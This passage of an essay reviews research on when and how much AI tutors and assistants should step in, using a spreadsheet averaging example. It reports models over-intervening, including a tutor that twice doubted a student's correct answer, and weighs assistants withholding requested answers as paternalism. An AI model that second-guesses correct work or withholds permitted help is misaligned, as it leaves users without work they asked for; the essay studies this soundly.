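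Seeing the whole attempt changed people's behaviour much less than the models'. On the six of 30 puzzles that the student could solve alone, the models' rate of intervention dropped from 72% to zero once they knew the answer was right, while people's stayed at about 40%. Some of the people's messages were praise, and others pointed out a bad step on the way to a right answer. Both are sensible if the goal is for the student to reason well, because a student who gets the right answer may still need feedback. Similarly, a user's yearly average of 300 can be correct even if a sales figure was typed into the wrong row.

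INT-BENCH also tested whether the help carried over to new problems. For 100 problems from each subject, the researchers generated a new problem requiring the same skill and gave it to the student with a record of the earlier problem and the teacher's help. The student's success rate with the record differed from its rate without it by −2 percentage points in mathematics, −4 in code and +4 in brain teasers, but none of these differences is reliable.

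Teo and colleagues think the teachers' messages may have been too specific to the first problem, but a record of that problem without any help made no reliable difference either. Unlike a person, the student model only has more text to read, and a small model may be unable to use that text however good the teaching was. The result gives no sign of a lasting benefit from the help, but it isn't strong evidence that a human student would have learned nothing.

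The comparison with people has limits as well. It covers only brain teasers, and more than half of the participants had no teaching experience. People were told to help the students solve the problems, while the models were told to teach the student to solve them "effectively and efficiently". If anything, a goal of teaching should have made the models more patient, though the word "efficiently" may have made them less so. Newer models than these four are now in use and may behave differently. Every teacher also had the correct solution from the start, but an assistant looking at a user's own work usually doesn't have one.

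### DICE: measuring whether an interruption helped

*DICE* (Pal, Ji and Srihari, 2026) argues that language-model tutors learn to interrupt from their training examples, which may partly explain why models interrupt so much. The people or models who write those examples can see the right answer, so they can always find something useful to say. A tutor trained on the examples learns to be equally decisive without having the same evidence. The examples also contain a tutor's reply to every student message, so they never show a tutor holding back.

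In one reported conversation, SocraticLM, a model trained to tutor by asking questions, helps a human student find the cost of printing and binding ten copies of a manuscript, including 8% tax. The student suggests 270, which is correct. The tutor replies that this seems to be the cost before tax, and the student changes the answer to 250. A few messages later the student returns to 270, and the tutor again suggests there may be a mistake. It accepts 270 only on the third attempt.

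To measure whether a comment was worth making, Pal and colleagues define its *Intervention Value*. This is the progress a student would be expected to make after the comment, minus the progress expected if the tutor had not intervened. For a state of the conversation *x* and a tutor action *a*,

IV(*x*, *a*) = μ(*x*, *a*) − μ(*x*, *a*₀),

where μ is average progress and *a*₀ is the choice not to intervene. They estimate both averages by having a model play the student several times from the same point, with and without the comment. Another model scores each continuation as 1 for helpful progress, 0.5 for partial progress and 0 for none.

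Suppose four continuations after a hint score 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and four without it score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Both sets average 0.625, so the hint's value is zero, even though the first average alone makes it look fairly useful. Counting how often students improve after a hint would miss this, because the count doesn't account for students who would have improved anyway.

Pal and colleagues report that nearly half of the interventions prescribed in the tutoring data had zero or negative value. They don't break this figure down by kind of intervention, and it depends on how well the simulated student imitates a real one, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

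The evidence that knowing the answer caused the problem is weaker. Interventions labelled in existing tutoring dialogues had lower value than those labelled in isolated steps, for both easier and harder versions of the problems, so difficulty doesn't explain the gap. But the model that wrote the labels had the correct answer for both the dialogues and the isolated steps. The gap may instead come from following an existing tutor's conversation, or from using invented student errors that were easier to correct.

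INT-BENCH doesn't contradict their argument, although its teachers intervened less when they had more information. Those teachers knew the correct solution in both conditions. The extra information was what the student would go on to do if left alone, which Intervention Value also estimates. Knowing the solution lets a tutor judge whether the student's current approach is right, but not whether the student is about to notice a mistake.

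### What DICE does with the measurement

DICE separates deciding whether to intervene from writing the reply. One model first picks from six actions, such as repairing the arithmetic, giving a conceptual hint, or accepting the student's work and moving on. Another model then writes the message. Training weights each label that prescribes an intervention in proportion to the intervention's estimated value, and ignores the label if that value is zero or negative. Labels that prescribe acceptance always get full weight, so the training corrects unnecessary interventions but doesn't check for missed ones.

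The system can also apply a threshold while running. One version intervenes only if the combined probability of the five active choices is above 0.8. If those probabilities measured need, this threshold would imply that an unneeded comment does four times as much harm as a needed one does good. Another version subtracts a fixed penalty from every active choice.

Pal and colleagues tested the system with a small model as the student. Each session had an easy, a medium and a hard problem on the same skill, with 20 turns to solve all three. The table compares the fixed-penalty version with four other tutors built on language models. Over-intervention means stepping in when the student is already right.

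| | Sessions with all three solved | Turns used | Over-intervention | Wrong final answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor trained on MathDial dialogues | 8.0% | 19.2 | 0.904 | 0.008 |
| Prompted to ask Socratic questions | 21.6% | 18.0 | 0.880 | 0.076 |
| SocraticLM | 37.6% | 14.9 | 0.420 | 0.400 |
| StratL, steered by a teaching strategy | 44.0% | 15.1 | 0.768 | 0.272 |
| DICE | 56.4% | 11.9 | 0.028 | 0.000 |

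A single error rate can mislead. The tutor in the first row hardly ever accepted a wrong final answer because it hardly ever accepted any answer. SocraticLM accepted answers more readily and approved far more wrong ones. DICE did better on both counts. Removing its separate step for choosing an action reduced the share of fully solved sessions to 21.6%.

The zero in the last column is largely due to an answer key. Before DICE accepts an answer, a checking model compares it with the correct solution, and another rule blocks any final answer that doesn't match. Without the checking model, the rate of wrong acceptances rose to 0.291. The model that chooses the action is also given the correct answer. The test therefore doesn't show how DICE would perform when only the conversation is visible, which is the situation Pal and colleagues set out to prepare tutors for.

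When the tutor in DICE decides not to intervene, it still approves the student's latest step before moving on. If the step was wrong, this confirms the error, which is worse than saying nothing. WEST and the teachers in INT-BENCH could simply wait. An assistant needs the same option, because users interpret "looks good" differently from silence.

All of these results come from simulated students and measure solved problems, not learning. Pal and colleagues chose simulation because nobody can take a real student back to the same moment and try again without the hint. A company with many users could estimate the effect of a suggestion by withholding it from a random share of them and comparing what happened next. This would give the average effect for each kind of situation, based on real users.

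### Choosing the moment in a spreadsheet

Suppose an assistant built into the spreadsheet program sees the user enter =SUM(B2:B13)/12 above three blank cells. It can't yet tell whether this is a mistake, and the user is about to see the result. If the result looks wrong, the user may fix the formula unaided within seconds. Waiting does little harm here, and the user's next action may show whether the formula was a mistake.

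An assistant has more reason to step in when the user starts copying the formula to a dozen other shops or attaches the file to an email. A warning after that is less useful because the user has more to undo. Sherlock was similarly designed to interrupt technicians only before serious damage or injury. The best time to speak depends on what the user is about to do, which a fixed delay, such as 30 seconds of inactivity, doesn't take into account.

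The assistant can also reduce the harm of being wrong. A small mark beside the cell interrupts the user much less than a window that covers the sheet. If needed help has a value of 3 and an unneeded mark does 0.2 of harm, the threshold falls to about 0.06, so a mark is justified even when a mistake is fairly unlikely. But if marks fill the sheet, users will stop looking at them.

In a chat, the user always speaks first, so stepping in means adding something the user didn't ask about. If the user asks only how to show the result in pounds, one sentence about the blank months takes a few seconds to read. Rewriting the formula without being asked could do much more harm, because it might replace a yearly average that the user wanted.

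The user's reaction helps the assistant decide whether to step in again. If the owner of the closed shop dismisses the remark about blank months, the assistant has learned something about the task goal for that shop, and repeating the remark about it would be the paper clip's mistake. The assistant has learned less about the other shops, some of which may still be waiting for their October figures.

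## Deciding how much help to give

An assistant that has decided to help the spreadsheet user still has to choose how much to reveal. It could point out that the 12 looks wrong, which leaves the user most of the work of fixing the mistake, or it could supply =AVERAGE(B2:B13), which leaves almost none.

### The assistance dilemma

Kenneth Koedinger and Vincent Aleven named this problem the assistance dilemma in a 2007 article. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes the benefits and drawbacks of giving little help or a lot. Learners who get little help have to work things out for themselves, which is good for learning, but they may flounder, get frustrated and waste time. Learners who get a lot of help receive information they would never have produced alone, but they may pay less attention and remember less.

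People who favour direct instruction and drill have long argued with those who favour discovery about how much help to give. Koedinger and Aleven didn't expect either side to turn out right. They wanted researchers to study each way help can vary separately, such as how soon feedback comes or how many solved examples a student sees, and to measure which setting works best for a given goal and level of knowledge. They called the dilemma unsolved because nobody had made those measurements.

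### What explanations add

Anderson, Corbett and colleagues describe an experiment with two versions of the LISP tutor. Both told students when a step was wrong, but only one explained why.

| | With explanations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with an error | 15% | 22% |
| Errors corrected at the first attempt | 65% | 38% |
| Score on a quiz straight afterwards | 90% | 91% |
| Score on the final exam | 76% | 80% |

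For every 100 exercise steps, students who got explanations made about 5 errors that took more than one attempt to correct, while students without them made about 14. But the explanations made no reliable difference to scores on either test. Students without them were rude about the tutor, even though they learned as much.

Jean McKendree first got the same result with the geometry tutor. Students made better progress during the exercises but gained no lasting benefit. When she rewrote the messages to fit the particular problems, students also did better at the end. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the two tutors differed in how much practice they gave. The LISP students did enough exercises to reach a high level even with poor help, though it took them longer, while the geometry students did a fixed number of problems and learned less when the help was poor.

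An assistant's user is more like the geometry students, and usually gets even less practice. Nobody will give the spreadsheet user ten more averages to calculate, so anything the user learns about blank cells has to come from this exchange. The explanation needn't be long. In a study of the algebra tutor, students did slightly better with terse messages than with longer ones in more natural English, though the difference could be due to chance.

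Another experiment kept the explanations the same and varied how freely the LISP tutor gave them. One version explained every error immediately. A second only put the error in bold type and a third did not point it out, but both would explain it if the student asked. A fourth never explained errors and only confirmed whether a solution was correct. Students who used the first three versions averaged 55%, 55% and 58% on later tests, while those who used the fourth averaged 43%. The fourth group also took about three times as long as the first and left a quarter of the exercises unsolved.

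The amount of help made little difference to how much students learned, as long as they could get enough to finish. It did affect how long they took, and students who got immediate explanations were the quickest. Students who could request help didn't necessarily ask for it early. With the silent version, they waited until they had a complete draft in 90% of the exercises.

### Three amounts of help in a chemistry lab

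*How Much Assistance is Helpful to Students in Discovery Learning?* (Borek, McLaren and colleagues, 2009) compared three amounts of help in a simulated laboratory. The 87 undergraduates had to heat food on an imaginary camping trip by mixing two solutions that release heat when they react. They were meant to discover that the rise in temperature depends on the concentration of the solutions. Halving the volume of both solutions halves both the heat released and the amount of water to warm, so the temperature rises just as much. Halving the concentration halves the heat but leaves the amount of water unchanged, so the temperature rises half as much.

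The low-help group got no hints and learned only at the end whether their solution was right. The middle group could ask for hints, which went from "What else do you need to make the solution?" to an instruction to drag a particular flask to the workbench. The program interrupted them only if they went far off track. The high-help group got an instruction before every step, and the program rejected any other action, even one that would have worked.

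| Average share of points | Low help | Middle | High help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the concepts | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Problems like those in the exercise | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The middle group did best on the concepts, and the students' comments may explain why. One complained about having to follow instructions: "It's like communist chemistry." Another wrote "It makes me feel really stupid", which Borek and colleagues take as a sign of too little help.

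This is weaker evidence than the table suggests. The difference came from two open-ended questions after a one-hour session. Technical faults also removed 63 students, all from the middle and high-help groups. Those two groups lost roughly six in ten of their students, and the middle one was left with only 16. If the faults were more likely to affect students who worked in a certain way, the three groups were no longer comparable. The program also led the middle and high-help groups through methods that the low-help group had to find alone, so the groups differed in what they practised as well as in how much help they had.

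A longer experiment with Deep Thought, the logic tutor, tested whether hints about the next step were better than none. Three instructors each taught a semester-long course twice, once with automatically generated hints and once without. In the courses with hints, students completed more proofs, were less likely to give up on the tutor and did better on its final test. Comparing each instructor's two courses controls for differences between instructors, but students weren't randomly assigned to the courses, so stronger students in some semesters could explain part of the result. The experiment also can't show how much a hint should reveal, because it only compared having hints with having none.

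### Solved examples and the work left to the learner

A worked example is a problem with its full solution, so it gives as much help as possible. Researchers had found that students often learn more by studying some examples than by solving every problem unaided. Borek and colleagues cite three chemistry experiments that instead compared students who alternated between examples and tutored problems with students who only solved tutored problems. The students who alternated learned no more, but they took less time.

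The likely reason is that a tutored problem already contains an example for anyone who needs one. Koedinger and Aleven, in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors*, a review from about 2021, point out that a bottom-out hint, which gives the student the answer to a step, turns that step into an example. The tutor later sets another problem on the same skill, which the student has to solve alone. An assistant that gives a user =AVERAGE(B2:B13) has provided the example but not the later problem.

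According to Koedinger and Aleven, studying examples before practising works well when the material is complex and based on principles, while people remember simple facts such as vocabulary better through practice. The spreadsheet user may lack either kind of knowledge. They will remember the fact that a function called AVERAGE exists after typing it a few times, but an example with small numbers would help more with the principle behind why three blank cells turn 400 into 300.

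A full answer can also teach if the learner thinks about it. The geometry students who lingered over bottom-out hints tended to improve more than those who copied them, and experiments with several Cognitive Tutors found that students learned more when the program had them explain their steps. But Schworm and Renkl (2006), in *Computer-supported example-based learning*, found that prompting learners to explain an example to themselves worked less well if the program also offered its own explanations. Their earlier paper, *Learning by Solved Example Problems*, reported that learners explained less to themselves when given explanations.

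Assistants could easily fall into the habit of asking a question and answering it in the same message. If an assistant writes "Why do you think 300 is too low?" and then two paragraphs about blank cells, the user will read the paragraphs. To get the user to think, the assistant has to stop after the question.

### Less help as skill grows

Wood and Wood (1999) describe tutoring in which the learner's performance determines the amount of help. A pupil who knows the material gets through with little or no help, while one who is struggling gets explicit hints and answers until they can continue alone. Other researchers have recommended full instruction for novices and less support as they improve. But Borek and colleagues note that this work doesn't specify how much help to give or when to reduce it.

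Hints don't fit this pattern neatly. In Roll and colleagues' study of the geometry tutor, students with little skill on a step did better later if they tried it than if they asked for help. Koedinger and Aleven conclude that hints that give a rationale mainly help students who have partly mastered a skill. In the chemistry experiment, too, students with better pretest scores gained most from being able to ask for hints.

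These findings are compatible if a beginner needs a different kind of help as well as more of it. The hint "Divide by the count of non-empty cells" is useful to someone who half knows how averages work. It may mean nothing to a beginner, who could still follow a solved example with two numbers. This explanation is plausible but needs testing. Koedinger and Aleven say researchers still need to run controlled experiments comparing explanatory hints with hints that only give the answer.

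Giving a medium amount of help would be a poor rule for an assistant, because what counts as medium depends on which extremes the researchers chose. In the chemistry lab, the medium option that did best was hints on request, which fell between no hints and step-by-step instructions. The same hints would be the least help in a comparison with worked examples and ready-made answers.

### Six ways to help with one formula

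Human tutors use several forms of help in one session. Merrill and Landes (1994), in *Tutoring*, analysed recordings of people learning LISP with a tutor. The tutors actively led the work. They confirmed good steps, added guidance while the student was on a promising path, and structured their feedback after mistakes so that the student still had work to do.

Suppose the spreadsheet user has now explained that only nine months have figures and that they want the average over those nine. An assistant could help in at least six ways, listed here roughly in order of how much they reveal:

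| Form of help | What the assistant writes | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm what is right | "Adding up B2:B13 is correct, and so is dividing the total by a number of months." | Find the fault and fix it |
| Point to the error | "The problem is the 12." | Work out why, and what to use instead |
| State the principle | "An average is the total divided by how many figures went into it. Blank cells add nothing to the total." | Apply the rule to this sheet |
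| Narrow the options | "Should you divide by the 12 cells in the range or by the 9 that have figures?" | Choose one and edit the formula |
| Show a parallel example | "Say C2:C5 has room for four scores, but only two are in: 6 and 8. =SUM(C2:C5)/4 gives 3.5. =AVERAGE(C2:C5) gives 7." | Transfer the method to column B |
| Give the answer | "Use =AVERAGE(B2:B13)." | Paste it |

How much a message reveals also depends on who reads it. "The problem is the 12" is practically the answer for the accountant who overlooked the blank cells, but a beginner might change the 12 to 11 and try again.

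Confirming that the sum is right lets the user stop checking it, but this is easy to neglect because it seems to add nothing. Koedinger and Aleven cite evidence that students learn more efficiently if the tutor explains why a correct step is correct, particularly the first time they get that kind of step right. The confirmation has to be true. If one of the nine figures is stored as text, telling the user that the sum is correct will send them looking in the wrong place.

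Pointing to the error works well for people who could have avoided it. LISP students whose errors were only marked in bold went straight back to fix them 80% of the time, and they did as well on the tests as students who got every explanation automatically. Pointing works less well when someone can see where the error is but not what is wrong, as the drop in first-attempt corrections from 65% to 38% shows.

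The parallel example is probably underused. It shows the whole method, so a beginner can follow it, but the user still has to adapt it to get their own result. This combines a worked example with a problem to solve straight afterwards, much like the alternation that saved the chemistry students time. It also works for a user in a hurry, since copying an =AVERAGE formula and changing the cell range takes a few seconds.

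The answer can also leave the user some thinking to do. After giving the formula, an assistant could ask, "What would your old formula give for a shop with only six months of 400?" A user who works out that it would give 200 has understood the mistake, but one who doesn't care can ignore the question and still have the formula.

### What AI help does to people taking notes

Experiments with language models have also begun to vary the amount of help. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, asked 30 people at the University of Michigan to take notes on three short video lectures. All had said they found note-taking difficult. They used a different version of a program for each lecture, and could always type their own notes and drag in text from the program.

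The versions differed in the text they provided. The first offered only a transcript of the lecture. The second added a short summary of what the lecturer had just said about every 15 seconds, which people could use to build their notes. The third produced finished, structured notes every minute or two. After each lecture, people took a test from memory and then revised their answers with access to their notes.

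| | Transcript | Short summaries | Finished notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average test score from memory | 11.9 | 13.9 | 10.3 |
| Average score after using notes | 13.3 | 15.3 | 12.1 |
| Share of imported passages that people edited | 26% | 40% | 8% |

People learned least from the version that did most of the work for them. The second row is more surprising, because the finished notes should have helped in an open-book test. They averaged about 300 words, compared with 170 for the summaries, and the researchers had checked the AI's text for accuracy beforehand. One participant had expected the notes to help but couldn't remember where anything was in them.

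The title claims more about engagement than the measurements support. People reported about the same mental effort with all three versions and were about equally likely to say they had been fully engaged. The evidence that they engaged less with the finished notes comes from the tests, the lack of editing and the interviews. The finished notes also came later than the summaries and in larger blocks, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the amount of help from the effect of its timing. Everyone took the test within minutes, so the results don't show how much they would have remembered a week later.

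People nevertheless preferred the finished notes, though the difference in ratings was reliable only between the notes and the transcript, not between the notes and the summaries. People learned most from the summaries, but the ratings didn't reflect this. A company that adjusts its assistant according to user ratings would therefore have no reason to choose the summaries, and might well choose the finished notes. Chen and colleagues warn that people naturally prefer to save effort, which makes over-reliance more likely.

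### Getting a model to hold back

Earlier experiments suggest that simply telling the model to give less away can fail in two ways. The model may not follow the instruction, as happened with GPT-5.2 in INT-BENCH when it was told to intervene only if truly necessary. (The models in that test also gave away full solutions more often than people did.) Or the model may withhold the answer but still intervene needlessly, as the Socratic tutor in the DICE tests usually did when the student was already right.

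An instruction to "ask questions instead of giving answers" tells an assistant to withhold answers, but not when to leave someone alone. Training seems able to teach both skills. DICE, which was trained to avoid unhelpful interventions, rarely interrupted correct work and still helped more students finish their problems than the Socratic prompt did. But DICE relied on an answer key, which an assistant rarely has.

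### When too little help does harm

A tutor can frustrate someone even when every question is reasonable. Suppose the spreadsheet user asks why the result is 300, and the assistant asks what an average is. The user replies, "The total divided by the number of months." The assistant then asks how many months are in B2:B13, and the user replies, "12." Both answers are correct, but the user is no closer to finding the fault. Asking how many of the cells contain a figure would have helped the user find it, but explaining it in one plain sentence would have been faster.

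A failed hint is a reason to reveal more next time, and a small calculation shows how strong a reason it can be. Suppose half of users know enough to use a hint that states the principle, and 80% of those would then fix the formula. The other half can't use the hint at all. Suppose also that, for a user who wants to learn, working out the fix is worth 5 more than being given the answer, and a failed hint wastes time and patience worth 2. If the hint works with probability *s*, it is worth trying when 5*s* is greater than 2(1 − *s*), so *s* must be above 2 ÷ 7, or about 29%.

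Suppose half of users can use a hint, and a hint works for 80% of them. The first hint then works for 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of all users, so it is worth trying. If it fails, the probability that the user can use a hint falls from 50% to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%, and a second hint of the same kind would work only 13% of the time. That is well below the threshold for trying another hint, so the assistant should move on to an example or the answer. A tutor that keeps rephrasing the same question ignores what the user's last reply revealed.

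For a user who gains nothing from working out the fix, even the first hint is a waste of time. (How an assistant can recognise such a user is a separate question.)

Questions can also harm someone who is already right, because people tend to take a question as a sign that they made a mistake. One student in the DICE paper gave up a correct answer after the tutor doubted it. If the owner of the shop that closed in September asks whether =SUM(B2:B13)/12 gives the average over the whole year, "Yes" is a complete answer. Asking "What do you think the 12 stands for?" might lead the owner to change a correct formula.

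## Deciding whether the user wants to learn or wants the work done

A question from an assistant may help a bookkeeping student learn but waste the time of a manager preparing for a meeting. Tutoring systems rarely have to work out which goal a user has, because the school has decided that students are there to learn. An assistant's user may want to learn, to finish the work, or both, and many users have probably not thought about it when they type "fix this".

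### One task goal, four purposes

Suppose four people each say that only nine months have figures and that they want the average of those nine. They have the same task goal, which =AVERAGE(B2:B13) achieves, but different purposes.

| User | Purpose | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Manager with a meeting in ten minutes | Finish | "Use =AVERAGE(B2:B13)." |
| Student on a bookkeeping course | Learn | "Blank cells add nothing to the total. What does that mean for the 12?" |
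| Owner who builds a similar sheet every month | Both | The formula, plus "AVERAGE skips blank cells, so it will stay right as you add months." |
| New treasurer of a sports club | Undecided | The formula, plus "I can show you why the old one came out low." |

An unwanted lesson is easier to notice than an unwanted answer. A manager who wants a formula and gets a question knows at once that the assistant has misread the situation, and can say so. A student who is trying to learn and gets the formula has a correct spreadsheet, may feel well served, and may not discover what they missed until the exam. A company will therefore learn much more from complaints about unwanted lessons than about unwanted answers.

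### Taking the request at its word

One view is that an assistant should give adults what they ask for. The manager knows about the meeting, what the job requires and which skills are worth having, and the assistant knows almost none of this. Holding back the formula for the manager's own good would be paternalism, which means overriding people's choices because you think you know better what is good for them.

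People also have good reasons to let some skills go. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. The paper doesn't count this as disempowerment, because the person can still see the world accurately and act on their own values. It also warns that an AI that substitutes its own value judgments for the user's risks disempowering the user, however good its intentions. An assistant that decides a shop manager ought to care about blank cells would be doing this on a small scale.

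An assistant that withholds an answer has often also misread what the user wants. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that having ChatGPT produce or finish a piece of work is over twice as common on the job as elsewhere. Even students don't always want the whole job done. Petrova's *Given permission to use AI, most college students show surprising restraint* (2026) describes a study of writing classes in which students with permission and guidance used AI mainly for brainstorming and research. And if the assistant withholds the formula, the user can get it from another program in seconds.

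The best reply to all this is that the user does decide, but "Fix this" expresses a wish for a working formula, not a decision never to understand averages. An assistant that answers everything instantly also influences people, because it makes asking easier than trying. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Fu, Steyvers and Smyth (2026) varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles, and people asked more often when the cost was lower. Respecting a choice also seems to require that the person knows what it involves. In the same study, predictions based on the performance of people who had requested help overestimated what they could do afterwards.

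### When satisfying help leaves people less able

The opposing view is that people misjudge what will help them. Teo and colleagues cite older research in which making learning take more effort lowered performance at first but improved retention. If so, a more useful lesson may feel worse. The people who took notes on video lectures remembered least when the AI gave them finished notes, yet they rated those notes at least as highly as the summaries that helped them remember more.

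*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports the trials with 1,222 participants mentioned earlier. In each of three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned people recruited online to work on problems with or without GPT-5 in a sidebar. They had given the model the problems and solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the answer. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

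| | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved alone, after AI help | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved alone, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after AI help | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The gap in the first column is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but someone in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could reach three by copying from GPT-5. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group. The second experiment fixed this by testing people before giving them the AI, and the gap shrank to 6 percentage points. The difference in skipping in that experiment could easily be due to chance.

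Later scores varied more with how people had used the AI than with whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group, and the few who hadn't used the AI solved 89%. But people chose how to use the AI, so these gaps may partly reflect differences in skill or motivation. The groups did about equally well on the initial test, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed such differences.

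Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Once answers take seconds, working alone may feel slower and harder than before. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments didn't test either explanation.

One can reasonably defend giving users the answers they ask for despite these results. The participants received a fixed payment for about fifteen minutes' work, and nobody had asked whether they wanted to get better at fractions, so taking the answers was a sensible way to finish. The control group also got more practice, so the gap may reflect the AI users' missed practice rather than harm from the AI. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested people immediately and can't say whether the effect lasts even a few hours. A manager who will continue to have an AI assistant may also not care how well they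 would do without it.

Even if users misjudge their own interests, an assistant may judge those interests less accurately than they do. GPT-4o often gave inconsistent estimates of a person's expertise from a single message, and long-term interests are harder to estimate than expertise. The experiments give an assistant good reason to warn a student that copying the answer may leave them unable to do the next problem, but they don't justify refusing the answer to someone who has heard the warning and still wants it.

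### Delegating a task and delegating a judgment

Some requests risk more than the loss of a skill. Sharma and colleagues call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They used Claude models to look for signs of this risk in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025.

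The most common severe risk was that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, which the classifier found in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software development. These figures describe potential harm. Signs of actual harm were rarer, though users who regret following advice may never come back to say so. Some users who sent personal messages written by Claude did come back, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

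In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of positive ratings than average. This supports the view that satisfaction is a poor measure of what serves people. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may want to defer, and deferring isn't always harmful; most patients defer to a doctor, for example.

Copying the spreadsheet formula carries little risk of this kind, because the manager gives up no important decision by doing so. But if the owner of several shops asks "which one should I close?", the answer depends partly on what the owner values, such as profit, the staff or a promise to a relative. An assistant can still do all the arithmetic, but it should show how the answer changes with those priorities and leave the choice to the owner. The owner then gets full help with the work, and the assistant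 doesn't assume they want a lesson.

### Assistance that leaves the user a part

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained programming assistants to write the predictable part of the code and stop where the programmer has a real choice. They define *empowerment* as the influence a person's actions have on what happens next. Typing predictable code has little influence, so an assistant can do it without taking much control from the programmer.

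The method cuts a finished program at a random point and has a language model estimate the probability of each piece of text that follows. It multiplies these probabilities and keeps the longest continuation for which the product stays above a threshold. The assistant then learns to suggest continuations of that length.

Suppose a user has typed =SUM(B2 and the model gives a probability of 0.95 to ":B13)", then 0.9 to a division sign, then 0.6 to "12". The running product is 0.95, then 0.86, then 0.51. With a threshold of 0.8, the suggestion stops after the division sign and the user chooses the divisor. The manager and the owner of the closed shop would choose different divisors, and the assistant leaves that choice to the user without having to infer which goal they have.

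Ellis and colleagues used a similar threshold in their simulations. In their study with people, they used a much looser one of about 0.06 because pilot participants tended to prefer it. At that setting, the assistant would also fill in the 12.

In the main study, 18 people worked on Python problems with both this assistant and an ordinary one limited to short suggestions. Fourteen of them said they would rather use the new one. The reported *p*-value of 0.015 is one-sided, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.03. The new assistant made 208 suggestions per person on average, compared with 333 for the ordinary one, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the ordinary assistant's.

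The study didn't measure whether anyone became a better programmer, and the method could work against that, because a beginner may need to practise the very things a language model can predict. For example, a bookkeeping student who types =AV would get the rest of =AVERAGE(B2:B13) at once. Empowerment in this sense means what people can do with the assistant present. That is what the manager wants, but the student also wants to learn to do the work without it.

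In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) give an assistant a different reason to hold back, which is to keep the user listening. In their model, a person's probability of following advice depends on how engaged they are. Each unneeded piece of advice cuts that probability by 30%, so someone who starts out following everything would follow only 34% of the advice after three unneeded tips (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Advice that prevents a mistake restores part of the loss. The assistant can't observe engagement directly, so it estimates engagement from the person's decisions and plans several steps ahead.

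Steyvers and Mayer simulated people who were always right on familiar tasks and right 30% of the time on unfamiliar ones. In one run of 100 decisions, they got 91% right when the assistant planned its advice, 85% when it always advised and 77% when it never did. In a wider set of simulations with the same basic settings, the figures were 87%, 84% and 65%. When the simulated people were right only 80% of the time on familiar tasks, the best plan was to advise every time. The simulated advice was never wrong, and Steyvers and Mayer have not yet tested their assumptions on real people.

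The simulated user in this model doesn't learn from practice. Their chance of getting an unfamiliar task right alone stays at 30% however many they try, so letting them struggle has no benefit. A planner for someone who wants to learn would need a model in which that chance rises with practice, and would then sometimes stay silent when it expected a mistake. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) works towards this for tasks where a person and a machine share control, such as performance driving. It tries to steer people into situations where they can learn while still performing well, instead of choosing between full help and none.

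The value of practice depends on what the user will do later. Suppose working out a spreadsheet fix takes five minutes longer than copying it, and understanding it saves one minute each time the problem comes up again. Learning the fix then saves time overall only if the problem comes up again more than five times. A manager who builds one such sheet a year will probably do better to copy the formula, while a student who has an exam next week and can't use an assistant during it should probably spend the five minutes. An assistant can therefore learn a lot about a user's purpose from whether they will have to do the task again, and whether they will have to do it alone.

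### Inferring the purpose, or asking once

Context often gives strong clues. A pasted exercise sheet suggests the user is taking a course, and a column headed "Q3 board report" suggests they are doing a job. How a person works can also help. *Not All Students Engage Alike* (2026) cites a study in which students who used ChatGPT mainly for debugging performed better but didn't learn more, while those who used it to explore concepts learned more but didn't perform better.

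These clues can mislead, though. The person who pastes an exercise may be the teacher writing the answer key, and the manager may be taking a course in the evenings. Behaviour reflects circumstances as well as purpose. *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) describes a University of Southern California study in which most students used AI to shortcut assignments unless their professors guided them towards more thoughtful use. An assistant that concludes from the shortcuts that these students don't want to learn would make the habit worse. If the assistant acts on an inference without mentioning it, the user has no chance to correct it.

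A more direct approach is to ask, "Do you want the fix, or would you like to work it out?" If the assistant remembers the answer, it can use it in many later conversations without asking again. Anthropic reports that Claude now asks for missing context, such as who a document is for, when a good result depends on it. The same question could also cover whether the user wants to learn or wants the work done.

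The assistant may apply a remembered answer too broadly. The bookkeeping student may want to learn about averages but not how to format a cover letter. The same student, working at midnight before a deadline, may want only the solution. People's stated aims are also unreliable. The German ninth-graders' requests, for example, matched their aims no more often than chance. A remembered answer should therefore apply to one subject, give way to the user's current request, and be easy to change.

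### Letting the user choose a learning mode

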